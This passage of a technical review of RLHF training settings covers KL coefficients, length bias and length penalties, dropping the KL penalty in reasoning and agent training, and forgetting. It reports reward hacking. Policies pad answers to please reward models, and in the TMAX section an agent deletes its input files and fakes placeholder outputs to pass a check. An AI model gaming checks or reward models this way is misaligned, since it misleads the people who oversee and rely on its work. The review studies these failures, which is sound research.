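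A rule that sets beta from the gap relies on the gap measuring something about the pair, such as how reliable its label is. But gaps also grow during training, and they tend to be larger for longer answers because log-ratios add up over tokens. The rule could therefore give long answers a different beta just because they are long. It also needs a constant for how strongly beta responds to the gap, and that constant may not transfer to other settings, just as the original 0.1 may not.

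He and colleagues move the reference policy instead, in online RLHF. They split the KL penalty, putting a share $\alpha$ on drift from the original reference and the rest on drift from the current policy. If the reward stays fixed and training converges, the policy stops changing and only the first part still matters. The run then ends where an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of $\alpha\lambda$ would have ended, where $\lambda$ is the configured KL coefficient. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the long-run coefficient is only 0.05, so the configured value overstates how strongly the run penalises drift from the original model. In a helpfulness test, PPO with the split penalty beat standard PPO in about 59 per cent of comparisons. It also earned more reward at the same drift, which a weaker penalty alone would not explain.

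## Limits on how much response length may change

People and reward models both tend to favour longer answers, so a policy can raise its score by writing longer answers that are no better. The preference in the labels can be slight. In the three preference datasets studied in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the longer answer won 56, 60 and 63 per cent of comparisons. Reward models trained on those datasets favoured length much more strongly. Among answers to the same prompt, their scores had an average correlation with length of 0.55 to 0.72.

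Stiennon and colleagues found a similar bias by having people edit summaries to improve them. When an edit made the summary longer, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the new version higher 89 per cent of the time, and human judges preferred it at the same rate. When an edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the new version higher only 66 per cent of the time, while the judges preferred it 76 per cent of the time.

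### Comparing answers at equal length

Stiennon and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer their policies' summaries if length played no part. They fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons with two inputs, the identity of each policy and the log ratio of the summary lengths:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(q_A - q_B + c\,\ln\frac{L_A}{L_B}\Big)$$

Here $q$ is a score for each policy, $L$ is the length of its summary, and $c$ is the effect of length. Setting the log ratio to zero gives the predicted preference at equal length. Suppose a policy writes 40 tokens where the human-written summary has 32, and the regression gives $q_A - q_B = 0.62$ and $c = 1$ (invented values). The log ratio is 0.22, so the sum is 0.84 and the predicted win rate is 70 per cent. At equal length, it would be 65 per cent.

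The actual correction was about the same size, lowering the preference for the trained policies by roughly 5 percentage points. The larger policy still beat the human-written summaries about 65 per cent of the time. Length explained about a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size. Some of that third may have been a real improvement in quality, since the trained policies improved most on coverage of the original post, and covering more usually takes more words.

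Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied the same idea to AlpacaEval, whose language-model judge compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Their regression has a separate length effect for each model and a term for the difficulty of each instruction:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\frac{L_m - L_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

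The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the tested model and the baseline. General quality is $\theta$, the difficulty of instruction $x$ is $\gamma_x$, and $\psi$ is how strongly a model responds to difficulty. The formula divides the length difference by its standard deviation $s$ and then applies tanh, so very large differences count for little more than moderate ones. The corrected win rate again leaves out the length term.

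To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 23 to 64 per cent before correction and from 42 to 52 per cent after it. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for this improvement was modest (p = 0.07). The correction can be gamed, since cutting most of a model's weak answers to a few characters raised its win rate from 3.7 to 12.2 per cent, even with a safeguard against this.

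Çağatan and colleagues, for example, still used length-controlled AlpacaEval in 2026 to compare clipping with their clipping-free method. Other benchmarks may not correct for length. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) noted in *SimPO* that Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions, had no length penalty. One rival method sometimes beat SimPO on Arena-Hard with answers about 50 per cent longer.

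### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of PPO's improvement came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on long-form questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD), with a KL coefficient of 0.04. They sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band, where any gain must come from something other than length.

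One study ran PPO both with a reward model and with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of simulated labellers compared both kinds of policy with the supervised model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO | 230 (+130%) | 257 (+27%) | 94 (+59%) |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
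| Win rate after PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Mean length with the length-only reward | 118 (+18%) | 252 (+24%) | 98 (+66%) |

The 2 per cent figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after PPO fell in the same length bands. With a KL coefficient of 0.12, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15 per cent. Stack's share may be higher partly because the supervised model's answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

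On WebGPT, length-only PPO must have improved answers in some way other than length, because choosing the longest of eight supervised answers gave even longer answers, with a mean of 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48 per cent. Without a KL penalty, length-only PPO had a win rate of just 53 per cent on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

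### Penalties in the reward

The most direct limit subtracts something from the reward as answers grow. Singhal and colleagues tried

$$R' = R + \Big(1 - \frac{L}{N}\Big)\,s_R$$

where $L$ is the answer's length, $N$ is a length they did not want PPO to exceed, and $s_R$ is a running standard deviation of the reward. Every $N$ tokens therefore cost one standard deviation. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward then failed to rise during training. On RLCD, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but won only 44 per cent of comparisons with ordinary PPO. If length is most of what a reward model has learned, a length penalty leaves the policy little else to optimise.

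A higher KL coefficient can also limit length, because KL per response grows with length. Tripling the coefficient to 0.12 cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, and the shorter answers beat ordinary PPO's 45 per cent of the time. Changing the preference data worked better for Stack, where Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the supervised model, and beat ordinary PPO 57 per cent of the time. But the same filtering left WebGPT's reward model barely better than chance.

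A reward can also aim for a target length and penalise answers that are too short. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, used

$$R_{\text{len}} = \exp\Big(-\frac{|L_{\text{target}} - L|}{L_{\text{target}}}\Big)$$

An answer 20 per cent over the target length scores 0.82, and one twice the target length scores 0.37. The experiments trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with the target set from a small validation set. In early trials, before token count was chosen as the measure of length, some summaries reached five times the target. The target suits a task with a known length, such as summarising news, and has to be set again for each dataset.

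### Length terms in preference losses

DPO can make a model's answers much longer than those in its training data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. Preferred answers were only 5 per cent longer than rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8 per cent longer in the summaries, but the trained models' answers were about twice as long as either. Meng and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant gave slightly shorter answers after DPO, so the problem depends on the model and the data.

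Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation gives

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the length in tokens. At $\alpha$ = 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. Training therefore learns less from pairs in which length could explain the choice.

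The effect of $\alpha$ depends on $\beta$, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability under the best policy by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, ten extra tokens multiply it by 0.37 at a $\beta$ of 0.1, but by 0.82 at a $\beta$ of 0.5. A team that changes $\beta$ or the tokenizer has to reconsider $\alpha$.

Park and colleagues varied $\alpha$ across their experiments. They used 0.01 for dialogue and 0.05 for summaries when plotting lengths, 0.2 and 0.5 when comparing win rates on summaries, and 0.1 when following a dialogue run over time. They tested only one model size, and Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that smaller models rely more on length. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) nevertheless lists a single $\alpha$ of 0.01 for its runs, which include Llama 3 8B.

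The penalty helped in the original experiments. At low betas, it shortened answers to the length produced by a beta of 0.5, with win rates nearly 20 per cent higher on dialogue and 15 per cent higher on summaries. In Meng and colleagues' four comparisons on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, its effect on the length-controlled win rate was smaller, ranging from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.3.

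Another approach divides each answer's log-probability by its length. SimPO does this without a reference policy:

$$-\ln\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5, based on tuning with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. On a supervised Mistral model, removing the division by length cut the length-controlled win rate from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent and produced long, repetitive answers.

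Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference policy and divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. Suppose training has raised every token's log-probability by 0.05 nats relative to the reference. A preferred answer of 200 tokens then has a log-ratio of 10, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of 5. This gap of 5 nats lowers the ordinary DPO loss, but the normalised loss is unchanged because both log-ratios are 0.05 after dividing by length.

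Dividing by length also changes the scale of beta. A normalised beta of 5 is equivalent to an ordinary beta of 0.1 when both answers are 50 tokens long, and 0.01 when both are 500. The value 5 comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which compared settings on UltraFeedback, starting from an early supervised model.

| Loss | Beta | Learning rate | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
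| DPO | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 5e-7 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1e-7 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 1 | 57.3 |

With three passes at the same learning rate, a beta of 5 did worse than 10 or 15. It came out best only in the single-pass run, where the developers tried no other beta for this loss. They kept 5 for their 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, retuning only the learning rate at the larger size. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used 5 for seven models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and 0.5 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

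### Truncation and overlong penalties

Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens, so every training run needs a maximum length at which generation stops. The simplest way to limit length through the reward is to give no credit for late answers. *SIRI* (2025) does this with a rule from the earlier DeepScaleR project, which gives a reward of 1 if a correct answer appears within the first $L$ tokens and 0 otherwise. The rule encourages shorter responses only when some correct answers fit within the limit and other attempts exceed it. *Tulu 3* instead gives −10 to any response that fails to finish and +10 to a correct answer.

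Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, argue that punishing cut-off responses adds noise, because sound reasoning can earn a bad score just for being long. They first excluded such responses from the loss, then added a penalty that increases gradually near the maximum:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[2pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

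DAPO set $L_{\max}$ to 20,480 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$, the width of the penalty zone, to 4,096. The penalty therefore starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −0.5 at 18,432 and −1 at 20,480. Because DAPO gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a correct answer at the maximum length earns 0, which is still more than a short wrong answer earns.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, adding one technique at a time. Excluding cut-off responses raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 30 to 36 per cent, and the gradual penalty later raised it from 38 to 41, a gain of about one problem out of 30. The researchers did not report results for other values of either length.

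Later projects changed the numbers or the rewards around them:

- *ReSPO* (2026) uses a zone of 4,096 tokens with a maximum of 8,192, so the penalty starts at half the maximum length instead of 80 per cent of it.
- *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) uses a zone of 2,048 tokens and gives −2 when the response contains no final answer in the required format, which makes the length penalty smaller relative to the range of rewards.
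- *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and therefore halves the penalty. Without that change, a correct answer at the maximum length would earn no more than a short wrong one.

Roitman gives a different formula, in which the penalty begins at $L_{\text{cache}}$, a "safe" length. With DAPO's numbers, the penalty would begin at 4,096 tokens, and a 12,288-token answer would lose half a point instead of nothing. A team that inherits these settings should check which formula its code uses.

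Some methods set no fixed limit and instead compare each response's length with that of other responses to the same prompt. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the rule for Kimi k1.5, in which the adjustment for a correct answer falls linearly from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. Wrong answers can lose points for length but cannot gain any for brevity. The rule adapts to each prompt's difficulty, but it still favours shorter correct answers when all of them are already short.

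### Percentage limits

None of these experiments trained policies to several percentage limits and compared the results, so they don't support a rule such as "no more than 10 or 20 per cent longer". *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports similar figures, but as a result rather than a limit. Its modified DPO loss produced answers 10 to 40 per cent shorter, with better performance. A team that has inherited a percentage limit should check whether it came from a test and, if it didn't, treat it as a local convention.

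Singhal and colleagues' results show how a 20 per cent limit could go wrong. It would have rejected ordinary PPO on Stack, where answers grew by 27 per cent, even though about half of the reward gain was unrelated to length. It would have accepted the length-only policy on WebGPT, where answers grew by 18 per cent.

The value of extra length also depends on how long the answers already are. When Stiennon and colleagues applied their Reddit-trained policy to news articles, it wrote summaries of 175 characters, compared with 314 for the human-written ones. In a regression on the ratings, another 100 characters was associated with 0.87 more points on a seven-point scale for the policy's summaries, but only 0.14 for the human-written ones.

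### Useful and wasteful growth in reasoning

In reasoning training, longer answers can be part of the improvement. Yu and colleagues saw almost no checking or backtracking at the start of training, but both became common later, and both require extra tokens. They also saw length stagnate or fall for long periods, so they judge a run by length and validation accuracy together.

The same training can lengthen answers that needed no improvement. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) examined problems that a model already solved in every attempt. Such problems provide no direct training signal under GRPO, because identical rewards give every response an advantage of zero, but the answers still grew longer. The paper attributes this to training on hard problems, which makes words such as "wait" and "however" more likely on all problems, and each of these words tends to start another stretch of reasoning.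 Answers grew more on hard problems, where the extra reasoning may help.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), which scaled this kind of training to a trillion parameters, reports the same pattern and calls it "length inertia". Answers to simple questions that the model had solved on its first attempt kept getting longer during training. In a separate test, a loose format rule let the model add endless garbled text after its answer, so length rose quickly while reward stayed flat. Requiring the response to end after a closing tag stopped this without a length limit.

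Responses can also become too short, which an upper limit on length does not catch. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO, while the paper's own reward made them grow without bound unless it included a length penalty.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues report in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* that length bias in learned reward models also remains a concern. A run that combines a learned reward with reasoning tasks can therefore have both problems. Average length can't separate them, but a team can log length separately for problems the starting model already solved and for those it did not. Growth on the solved problems is probably waste, while growth on the others is justified only if accuracy on them rises too.

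## Reasoning and agent training, where the KL penalty is often dropped

Most of the KL targets and coefficients described so far come from training against learned reward models. Models trained on mathematics, programming or tool use often receive a verifiable reward instead, such as 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of the RLHF course that developers of reasoning models often left out the KL penalty to help the models learn.

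### What a checker changes

A learned reward model is reliable only near its training data, so the policy's distance from the reference is a rough guide to how much to trust the reward model's score. A checker doesn't have this weakness. A unit test returns the same result for the same program, and a correct answer to an equation is still correct, even if the policy has drifted 50 nats from the reference.

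In theory, a small penalty should also subtract very little from the training objective. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem with probability $p$. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that the closest policy that always solves it keeps the reference's correct answers in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. Its KL divergence from the reference is $-\ln p$ nats, or 4.6 nats for a problem that the reference solves once in a hundred attempts. With a coefficient of 0.04, the penalty is 0.18, while the average reward rises from 0.01 to 1.

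Real runs drift much further than this minimum, because training also changes wording and adds reasoning steps. The penalty adds up over the tokens, while the reward for a correct answer stays at 1. At a coefficient of 0.04, a drift of 0.01 nats per token produces a penalty of 0.4 over 1,000 tokens and 8 over 20,000. A coefficient that gives a mild penalty for short answers can therefore give one that outweighs the entire reward for long answers.

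A policy can still exploit a faulty checker. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, with an automatic check of each result. For a revised version of the paper, they had another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, review their 14,601 tasks. It flagged 76 per cent for checks that could pass incomplete work, and another 11 per cent for leaving the answer or the tests where the agent could find them. It found no problem in 8 per cent. The researchers then repaired most of the faulty tasks and removed the rest.

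Their trained 9-billion-parameter model also took shortcuts in evaluation. In one task, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand, but received no credit from the check.

When a check accepts a shortcut, a KL penalty offers little protection, because the exact solution to the penalised objective multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor. If the reference policy solves a task legitimately in 10 per cent of attempts and exploits the check in 0.1 per cent, exploits make up about 1 per cent of passing responses at any coefficient. If it solves the task legitimately once in 100,000 attempts and exploits the check at the same rate as before, exploits make up 99 per cent. Fixing the check, or removing tasks that the model can't yet solve, will reduce exploits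 more than raising the coefficient.

### From 0.04 to zero

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, used a KL coefficient of 0.04 to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with responses limited to 1,024 tokens. It gives no reason for the coefficient. Because GRPO normalises rewards, the penalty for 25 nats of drift at this coefficient cancels one standard deviation of reward.

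The questions had known answers, but the reward came from a learned reward model. The paper therefore provides no evidence that a KL coefficient of 0.04 suits training where a checker supplies the reward.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes training on mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools. The developers removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement" and report no comparison with runs that kept it. Judge models, rather than mechanical checkers, decided whether some answers were right. The loss for agent training has no KL term either. A later stage trains general behaviour, partly with learned reward models, and the report mentions no penalty there. *GLM-5* is thus a precedent for dropping the penalty in reasoning and agent training, but weaker support for dropping it with a learned reward.

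According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use no KL penalty and keep no reference policy. This saves the memory and computation needed to run a second model over every response.

| Source | Training task | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath*, 2024 | Mathematics, with a learned reward model | 0.04 |
| Tang and Munos, 2025 | Mathematics | 0.001 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025 | Mathematics, science and tool use | 0 |
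| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Mathematics | 0.05 to 1 |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025, asynchronous runs | Mathematics | 0.005 |
| *GLM-5*, 2026 | Reasoning and agent tasks | 0 |
| Kimi K3, 2026, as reported by Lambert | Full recipe | 0 |
| Ivison and colleagues, 2026 | Terminal tasks | 0 |

The KL coefficient did not fall steadily. Researchers were still testing values above 0.04 in late 2025, and Lambert gives a fixed coefficient of 0.05 for the open-instruct training library. Ivison and colleagues built their system on that library but set the coefficient to 0. Anyone who copies their other settings but not this one could train with a penalty by accident.

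### What the penalty cost in TMAX

Ivison and colleagues report one of the few direct observations of what a KL penalty does in agent training. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small penalty made the collapse less severe, but the overall reward was lower than in runs without it. They do not give the coefficient they tried or the size of either effect, so other teams can't use the result to choose a value.

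Their way of choosing the final model also favours training without a penalty. They tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best one, so a collapse late in the run wasted computing time but did not harm the final model. A team that uses the last checkpoint, or wants to train for much longer, would benefit more from a milder collapse.

Lower training reward does not necessarily mean a worse agent, either. The observation comes from the first version of the paper, before the researchers repaired their checks, so some of the reward lost under the penalty may have been for incomplete work that the checks wrongly accepted.

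Training without a penalty did not visibly damage related skills. The 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects, rose from 44.0 to 53.5 per cent. Its accuracy on AIME mathematics problems, with terminal access, rose from 73.3 to 91.1 per cent. Both tests measure the kind of problem-solving that the training encouraged, so they give little information about its effect on skills such as writing or declining harmful requests.

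The same recipe, including the zero KL coefficient, raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of realistic terminal tasks, at all four model sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The largest model trained for fewer steps and scored slightly lower on an easier version of the benchmark, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. A KL penalty was therefore not essential at any of these sizes, but without matching runs that used one, we can't tell whether zero was the best value.

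### Reasons to keep a penalty

Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs needed a small KL penalty to stay stable. Verma's guide, which deals mostly with verifiable rewards, also keeps a small penalty. Ivison and colleagues' runs did not need one, possibly because they had other protections, including DPPO in place of ordinary clipping and 32 responses per prompt instead of 8.

A compromise for long runs is to keep the penalty but update the reference policy, as in the iterative version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes. After a period of training, the current policy generates new responses, and the reward model trains on them together with 10 per cent of its earlier data. The current policy then becomes the new reference, and training continues with the updated reward model.

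Each reset weakens the hold of the original model. If every phase reaches its exact solution and the reward stays the same, the policy after $k$ phases is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\lambda}\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original reference. This is the solution for a single phase with a coefficient of $\lambda/k$, so four phases at 0.04 end where one phase at 0.01 would have ended. If the reward model changes between phases, the same formula applies with $k\,r$ replaced by the sum of the different models' rewards. The logged KL falls to zero at every reset, so a team that has a total KL budget needs to keep a copy of the original model and measure drift from that as well.

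Runs that mix verifiable and learned rewards can vary the KL coefficient between prompts. For example, a team could penalise drift on dialogue prompts scored by a reward model and leave mathematics prompts unpenalised. Wang and colleagues needed larger coefficients for harmlessness than for helpfulness to reach the same drift. But all prompts share the same weights, so unpenalised training on mathematics can still change the model's dialogue, and teams need to measure KL separately in each domain.

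### Drift from the sampling policy

Agent training has a stability problem that the KL penalty does not address. An agent reads the output of each command before writing the next, so one attempt can run to 20 turns or more. Asynchronous systems keep updating the policy during an attempt so that processors don't sit idle. In *GLM-5*, a single attempt could contain text from several versions of the policy. By the time the optimiser trains on that text, the current policy might give some of its tokens quite different probabilities.

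Differences between the generation and training software add to this mismatch. At the first step of a run, the policy and the reference are identical, so the true KL between them is zero, but the two programs may already assign different probabilities to the same token. Ivison and colleagues found large differences in Qwen 3.5 and greatly reduced them by computing the final layer at higher precision. The older Qwen 3 did not show the same large differences, so whether the fix is needed depends on the model.

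Small differences between the current and sampling policies also add up over a long attempt. Suppose the log-ratio between them varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The probability of the whole sequence then typically shifts by a factor of about 1.4 over 1,000 tokens and about 4 over 20,000 tokens.

Multi-turn attempts add another difficulty, because one unusual token can change a command and its output. The rest of the attempt then starts from a situation the current policy might rarely reach, and adjusting for the probability of each later token does not correct for this. Ivison and colleagues saw instability increase after 10 turns and saw none in pilot runs with fewer than 5. Attempts with more turns also tend to be longer and use older samples, and the researchers did not separate these possible causes.

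The usual remedy is to ignore tokens on which the policies disagree too much. In its reasoning stage, *GLM-5* compares the probabilities that the training and generation software give each token under the same model weights, and drops any token whose ratio is outside the range 0.5 to 2. The report calls the upper limit beta, so `beta: 2` copied from this recipe is not a KL coefficient.

In its agent stage, *GLM-5* uses a single ratio between the current policy's probabilities and those recorded during generation. This ratio accounts for both software differences and policy updates made after generation. A token whose ratio is outside the allowed range contributes no gradient, whereas PPO would still train on it if the update moved the ratio back toward the range. The developers also discard an attempt if the oldest policy version that contributed to it is too far behind the current one, but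 they do not give the cut-off.

They found it important to pass the exact tokens from generation to training. If the system passes only text, the training software has to tokenize it again and may split it differently. The recorded probabilities would then belong to a different token sequence.

Ivison and colleagues use DPPO with a threshold of 0.1, which lets a token's probability move by up to 10 percentage points before further movement stops counting. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 also drops tokens whose log-ratio falls outside a set range. Like PPO's clipping, none of these rules limits total drift over a run. A team that replaces a KL penalty with one of them gains protection against stale or mismatched samples but loses a restraint on how far the model moves from the original.

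### Forgetting without a penalty

Distance from the original model can matter even with a perfect checker, because the policy may lose skills the checker does not test. Removing the penalty does not necessarily make this distance grow without limit. Lambert shows a run that trained the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 with GRPO and a KL coefficient of zero. Over about a million attempts, KL rose at first and then fluctuated while the reward climbed.

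One explanation, from Shenfeld and colleagues, is that on-policy training can only reinforce answers the policy already gives, because it uses responses the current policy has just written. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.2, another with probability 0.05, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. Reinforcing every correct answer moves the probabilities of those two answers towards 0.8 and 0.2, a drift of 1.4 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on only the rarer answer also makes the model always right, but leads to a drift of 3.0 nats.

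They prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies, which they acknowledge generally excludes neural networks. The result explains a tendency but does not guarantee a particular amount of drift.

The experiments support that tendency. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method, then tested existing skills such as general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. Scores on these skills barely changed as the model learned the new task with GRPO, but fell substantially as it improved on the task with supervised fine-tuning.

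The KL between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much each model forgot. The often-quoted $R^2$ of 0.96 comes from a small image classifier. The researchers trained a three-layer network on two tasks together, telling even digits from odd ones and recognising items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digit task alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The figure was 71 per cent in the language-model experiments, which the researchers attribute to noise in measuring KL and accuracy. Lambert quotes the 0.96 in his lecture without naming the experiment.

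In the classifier experiment, KL predicted forgetting much better than the size of the weight change did. The best predictor was the KL with the original model first, the reverse of the order in an RLHF penalty. The RLHF order did almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93, so the KL logged by most training software is probably good enough for comparing runs.

Low drift, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to protect old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its starting point. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

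A KL penalty reduces drift, but in the InstructGPT experiments even a very strong one failed to restore lost skills. The model may have lost some of these skills during supervised fine-tuning, which produced the reference policy, and a penalty can't recover skills that the reference policy lacks.

The *RL's Razor* results also do not cover the runs that most often drop the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on samples from older policies, which asynchronous agent training uses, and they say the relationship between KL and forgetting remains unknown for the largest models. Their reinforcement learning runs on language models used only one model size, so they do not provide a KL threshold for serious forgetting that would apply to other sizes.

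*GLM-5* deals with forgetting after the main training. Its developers note that training on one objective after another can erode earlier skills, so they finish by having the model learn from its own earlier checkpoints. The model writes a response to a prompt from an earlier stage, and each token receives the advantage

$$A_t = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

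where the teacher is the final checkpoint from that stage. A token to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.4 and the current policy 0.1 has an advantage of +1.39, so training makes it more likely. If the current policy gives it 0.8, the advantage is −0.69.

On average, this update reduces the KL between the policy and the teacher at each token. It has the same effect as a KL penalty with an earlier checkpoint as the reference policy and no task reward. *GLM-5* therefore removes the KL term while the model learns reasoning and agent tasks, then trains almost entirely on a KL term in the final stage.

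## What a threshold can and cannot guarantee as a safety margin

Some teams keep the KL penalty as a safeguard, while others drop it. Aouad and colleagues describe a consensus in alignment research that a trained policy should stay within a fixed KL budget of its reference policy to prevent overoptimisation. A budget that has worked well for years is not necessarily a safety margin in the engineering sense.

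### What a safety margin needs

An engineer who rates a steel cable for two tonnes has loaded similar cables until they broke, perhaps at ten. The engineer therefore knows the margin between the rating and the breaking load, and the conditions (the grade of steel, the temperature, the wear) under which it holds. If a cable has carried two tonnes for years without breaking, but nobody has ever loaded a similar cable further, its margin is unknown.

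Few RLHF thresholds come with a comparable breaking test.

| Value in use | Where failure appeared | Conditions of that finding |
|---|---|---|
| KL target of 6 nats | Nobody reported looking for it | 24-token continuations by GPT-2 |
| KL coefficient of 0.02 | Poor human ratings at 0 and at 2 | InstructGPT, with pre-training text mixed in |
| KL budget for one reward model | At the peak of the gold reward, which differs between reward models | Simulated preferences |
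| Clip range of 0.2 | Low scores with no limit at all | Simulated robots |
| Four passes over each batch | Instability at about 8 passes, collapse in most configurations by 16 | GRPO on mathematics, models up to 7 billion parameters |
| Blocking falls in token probability of 0.5 or more | Instability when only falls of 0.8 or more were blocked | One 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,460 problems |
| DPO beta of 0.1 | No fixed point, since it moves with the data, learning rate and run length | Several models and datasets |
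| Answers at most 10 or 20 per cent longer | No test of such a limit | – |

The limits on passes and on falls in probability come closest to safety margins, because researchers loosened both until training failed. They protect the stability of training, but a stable run can still produce a policy that exploits its reward.

### How a tuned value comes to look like a margin

Ziegler and colleagues chose KL targets to make their runs comparable. TRL then made 6 nats a default without the conditions that value had suited. The DPO beta of 0.1 became standard although it had barely been tuned, and Verma's table lists its settings as a "safe range". Most of these steps are documented, but the link between Ziegler's targets and TRL's default is inferred.

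A team that treats the edge of its usual range as the edge of danger is making an inference. If it keeps drift below 6 nats and gets good answers, it learns nothing about 12 nats. Its results would look the same whether the limit was just short of failure, far too strict, or unrelated to the failure it worries about. Yet each uneventful run makes the limit look better supported. Some failures also go unnoticed. For example, the Pythia policies that learned to run words together earned high rewards even after the KL penalty.

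### How common a behaviour can become within a KL budget

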